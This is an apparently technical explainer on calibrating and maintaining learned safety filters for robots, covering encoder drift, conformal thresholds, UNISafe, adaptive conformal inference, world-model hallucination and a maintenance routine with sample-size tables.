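In the earlier two-number encoder, the first number represents liquid and the second the darkness of the floor, so the stored target for a spill on a pale floor is (1, 0). Suppose an update swaps the order of the encoder's two outputs. A dry, dark floor now has the embedding (1, 0), which matches the stored target, so the predicate reports a spill. A real spill on a pale floor has the embedding (0, 1), at distance 1.41 from the target, and the predicate misses it. The new encoder is as informative as the old one, but the stored target now represents a dry, dark floor.

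Re-encoding the reference picture with a new encoder corrects the target but not the threshold. If the new encoder doubles every number in its output, all distances double, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts only views that used to be within 0.25 of the reference.

Real changes to an encoder are less regular. In the scene pairs of Mootz and colleagues, the median distance between paired scenes was 0.000012 of the distance between unrelated scenes with the original world model's encoder. With the version trained jointly on safety labels, the fraction was 0.011, about 900 times larger. Multiplying all the embeddings by a constant would not have changed this fraction, so no conversion factor can convert a threshold for one encoder into a threshold for the other.

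These encoders came from separate training runs in a simulated maze, so the figures do not measure how much a routine update would change the distances in a deployed robot policy. An engineer can measure this for a particular update by encoding the stored calibration images with the old and new encoders and comparing their distances to the target. The grounding tests also need repeating, because the new encoder may omit a hazard that the old one represented.

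The calibration theorem that Mootz and colleagues use requires the encoder and the scoring rule to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration hazards. Fine-tuning an encoder on the calibration runs breaks this condition and can bring their spill frames unusually close to the target, which makes the threshold too low for new runs. Trying five encoders on the same 40 runs and keeping the best has a similar effect. Mootz and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their 600 calibration episodes and 400 test episodes only after fixing all models and settings.

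### When the filter changes the robot's behaviour

Engineers often collect calibration runs before they switch the filter on. Once the filter is active, the robot may back away from a spill and see it from angles that no calibration run contained. A planner that selects actions for favourable predicate values also changes the robot's views.

In one experiment in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) trained a safety value function for a simulated car on runs by the unfiltered task policy. They observed errors when a filter took over part of the driving, and attributed them to the car reaching different states.

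Recalibrating on filtered runs does not fully solve the problem, because the new threshold changes when the filter intervenes, which changes the runs again. The engineer can then freeze the new threshold and test the complete system on fresh hazard runs. If the true miss rate were 10% or more, the chance of 29 independent runs without a miss would be at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. The fresh runs need not resemble the old calibration runs, but they must be representative of future use.

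### Predicting when a world model will be wrong

A filter can also fail because its world model predicts a plausible future that doesn't happen. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studied this with a 350-million-parameter model trained on 200 simulated tasks. Sometimes the encoder and decoder redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one. Sometimes a predicted sequence included an impossible event, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point. The model could also predict nearly the same future whatever action it received.

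A model that ignores actions is particularly dangerous for a safety filter, because braking and continuing then look equally safe. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the recorded actions and measuring the prediction error again. If the error rises by less than 10%, they count the model as ignoring actions.

They also propose three warning signals that need no labels:

- Decode the predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again, and measure how far the result is from the prediction.
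- Repeat the prediction with different random noise and measure the disagreement.
- Measure how much the prediction still changes in the later steps of its computation.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the typical amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with prediction quality. This correlation is strong, but it does not establish a signal level below which an action is safe.

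Correcting the model may require retraining the encoder, which would invalidate every stored target and threshold. On ten unfamiliar tasks, the original model's predicted images were about 12 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 runs of random actions per task. Retraining only the part that predicts motion left the predictions 11.3 decibels worse than the repeated frame, while retraining the encoder and decoder as well made them 2.7 decibels better.

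An encoder trained on broader data may last longer before it needs replacing. Hansen and Wang's own encoder reconstructed images at 38.3 decibels for familiar tasks but 17.3 for unfamiliar ones, while the best off-the-shelf encoder reached 36.5 and 36.6. An engineer who expects the robot to enter new rooms could start with such an encoder and freeze it, although good reconstruction does not prove that embedding distances respond to the hazard.

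### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A filter can instead keep the robot away from situations unlike those in the world model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes such a filter, UNISafe. In the paper's motivating example, a simulated car enters a forbidden rectangle that is absent from the training data, and the world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe position. The predicted state looks normal, so checking it for danger does not detect the failure.

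UNISafe therefore checks the transition that led to the state. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement, u. The measure subtracts the random variation that each network expects, so ordinary noise does not count as lack of knowledge. The filter then replaces the failure classifier's score ℓ with

min( ℓ, κ(ε − u) )

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a scaling constant. If ℓ = 0.5, κ = 1, ε = 1 and u = 1.2, the new score is −0.2, so the state counts as a failure although it looks safe. Reachability analysis with this score makes the filter intervene before the robot is forced into unfamiliar territory.

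Conformal calibration sets ε from runs that resemble the training data. Its guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar, but not how many unfamiliar ones it misses. In a simulation where the training data contained no failures, the value function recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones, but raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%.

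Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They used 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Incomplete | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent reachability filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with ordinary noise included in u | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

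UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it intervened about five times as often as the ordinary reachability filter. Including ordinary noise in the measure prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation, so their method does not cover a new carpet or a dirty lens. They also warn that a prediction can be wrong even when the situation is familiar.

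### Adjusting the filter during operation

The filter by Huriot and colleagues adjusts how cautious it is at every step, using adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal calibration for data that arrive in sequence. Before each action, the filter predicts a safety value. After the action, it computes an updated value from the new camera image. If the updated value is lower, the difference is that step's error score.

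The filter accepts a proposed action only if its predicted value exceeds the required minimum by a margin. This margin is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the past error scores, where αₜ changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest score exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Huriot and colleagues used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 for a simulated car. Each error lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to widen the margin, and each step without an error raises αₜ by 0.01. The changes cancel out when one step in five is an error. When αₜ is close to zero, the margin becomes infinite and the fallback policy takes over.

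With these settings, the share of errors in T steps exceeds 20% by at most 17/T. The limit is therefore 21.7% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 100, but for 20 steps it is above 100% and rules nothing out. The bound does not assume exchangeability, so it holds even while the environment changes.

However, it bounds only the long-run average error rate, so errors can cluster. After 80 consecutive correct steps, αₜ rises from 0.2 to 1, and it then takes 25 consecutive errors to return to zero. On a robot that acts 15 times per second, those errors would last 1.7 seconds, long enough for the robot to hit a person's hand. The bound guarantees nothing about the next run, or about the one moment in a run when the hand is near.

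In a second simulation, a car had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The figures below are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter with α = 0.2 had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed one and reached about as many goals. But a step counted as unsafe when the learned value function was negative, not when the car hit something, so the comparison is wrong if that function misjudges an obstacle.

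The same problem affects the adaptation, because the filter uses its own updated value as ground truth. A guarantee about physical errors would require feedback on what happened. For a spill predicate, someone would have to check the floor after every run, since a missed spill raises no alert. When the filter stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the proposed action would have caused harm.

### Comparing the prediction with the next image

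Cao and Bansal (2026) constructed a case in *When World Models Lie* where both of these filters fail. A simulated car drives onto a slippery patch that makes it 1.5 times as fast as in the world model's 1,500 training runs. With UNISafe, the disagreement among the networks stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The car also crashed with the adaptive filter, whose error score stayed at zero for several steps because its value function had learned from the same incorrect world model and its successive estimates were consistent.

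Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the next image. This distance rose sharply when the car reached the patch. Their filter applies the adaptive rule to recent distances to set a radius, then searches for the lowest safety value among the latent states within that radius of the prediction. For example, if the predicted state has a value of 0.5 but the lowest value within the radius is 0.1, a filter with a threshold of 0.15 switches to the fallback policy. In the test, the filter steered the car away in time.

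This feedback needs no human labels because the robot receives the next image anyway. The search needs a maximum radius because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physically possible. Cao and Bansal set this maximum using 100 calibration runs in a simulated manipulation task and 30 on a real arm.

The real arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded successes and failures with four filters, for a total of 480 runs. When the world model received camera images ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others, but this was within the 67 milliseconds that the arm's control rate allowed.

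In the simulated task, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers changed the world model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the arm. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the most tasks safely.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings for the real arm, the guarantee is that in at least 75% of runs, the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the run's T steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, this limit is 56%. The guarantee also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's recovery movements can violate this assumption.

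The filter can also react only after an error appears in the embedding, so it would not detect the hidden coordinate in the two-coordinate system from the previous section.

### A maintenance procedure

Adaptive filters can compensate for some errors, but they cannot fix a predicate whose target no longer represents the hazard. An engineer can combine these filters with a routine like this one.

1. Freeze the encoder, image cropping and resolution, camera settings, distance function, reference images, thresholds, policy and filter under a single version number. Store the reference and calibration images themselves, since embeddings alone are useless after an encoder change.
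2. Log every predicate's distance, every intervention and the world model's prediction error at each step. Save images from both sides of the threshold. Have people label a random sample of runs without alerts, because this is where missed hazards will be.
3. Check the printed card and one staged hazard regularly. Set the tolerance from the smallest margin that matters. In the grasp example, this is 0.006, the gap between the threshold and the last frame before the grasp.
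4. Recalibrate after a change of encoder, camera, floor, policy, planner or filter, or when a regular check exceeds its tolerance. Until this is finished, lower the robot's speed and force limits, which do not depend on the encoder.
5. Investigate if a sample of labelled hazard runs contains too many misses. With a true miss rate of 10%, five or more misses in 20 runs would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. However, this rule would detect a doubling of the miss rate to 20% only 37% of the time, so a sample with fewer misses is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

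How much new data the engineer needs depends on the kind of drift. If only the encoder changes, the engineer can re-encode the stored calibration images and needs no new runs. But if the policy uses the same encoder, its behaviour may change too, and the old runs may no longer be representative. If the scene, sensor or behaviour changes, the engineer needs new labelled hazard runs. Retraining a world model mainly requires ordinary recordings, but the engineer then has to retrain and retest any filter that depends on it.

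The minimum number of new hazard runs follows from n ≥ 1/α − 1, the condition Mootz and colleagues state for their calibration. The last column assumes the engineer sets the threshold at the largest score, and gives the number of independent runs needed for 95% confidence in that particular threshold.

| Required share of hazard runs without a missed frame | Minimum runs | Runs for 95% confidence |
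|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 98% | 49 | 149 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

These numbers apply to each hazard separately. For a robot with four hazards, 90% requires 116 staged runs, which take just under ten hours at five minutes each, and 99% requires about 100 hours. The engineer has to repeat the runs whenever the camera, the rooms or the robot's behaviour changes substantially.
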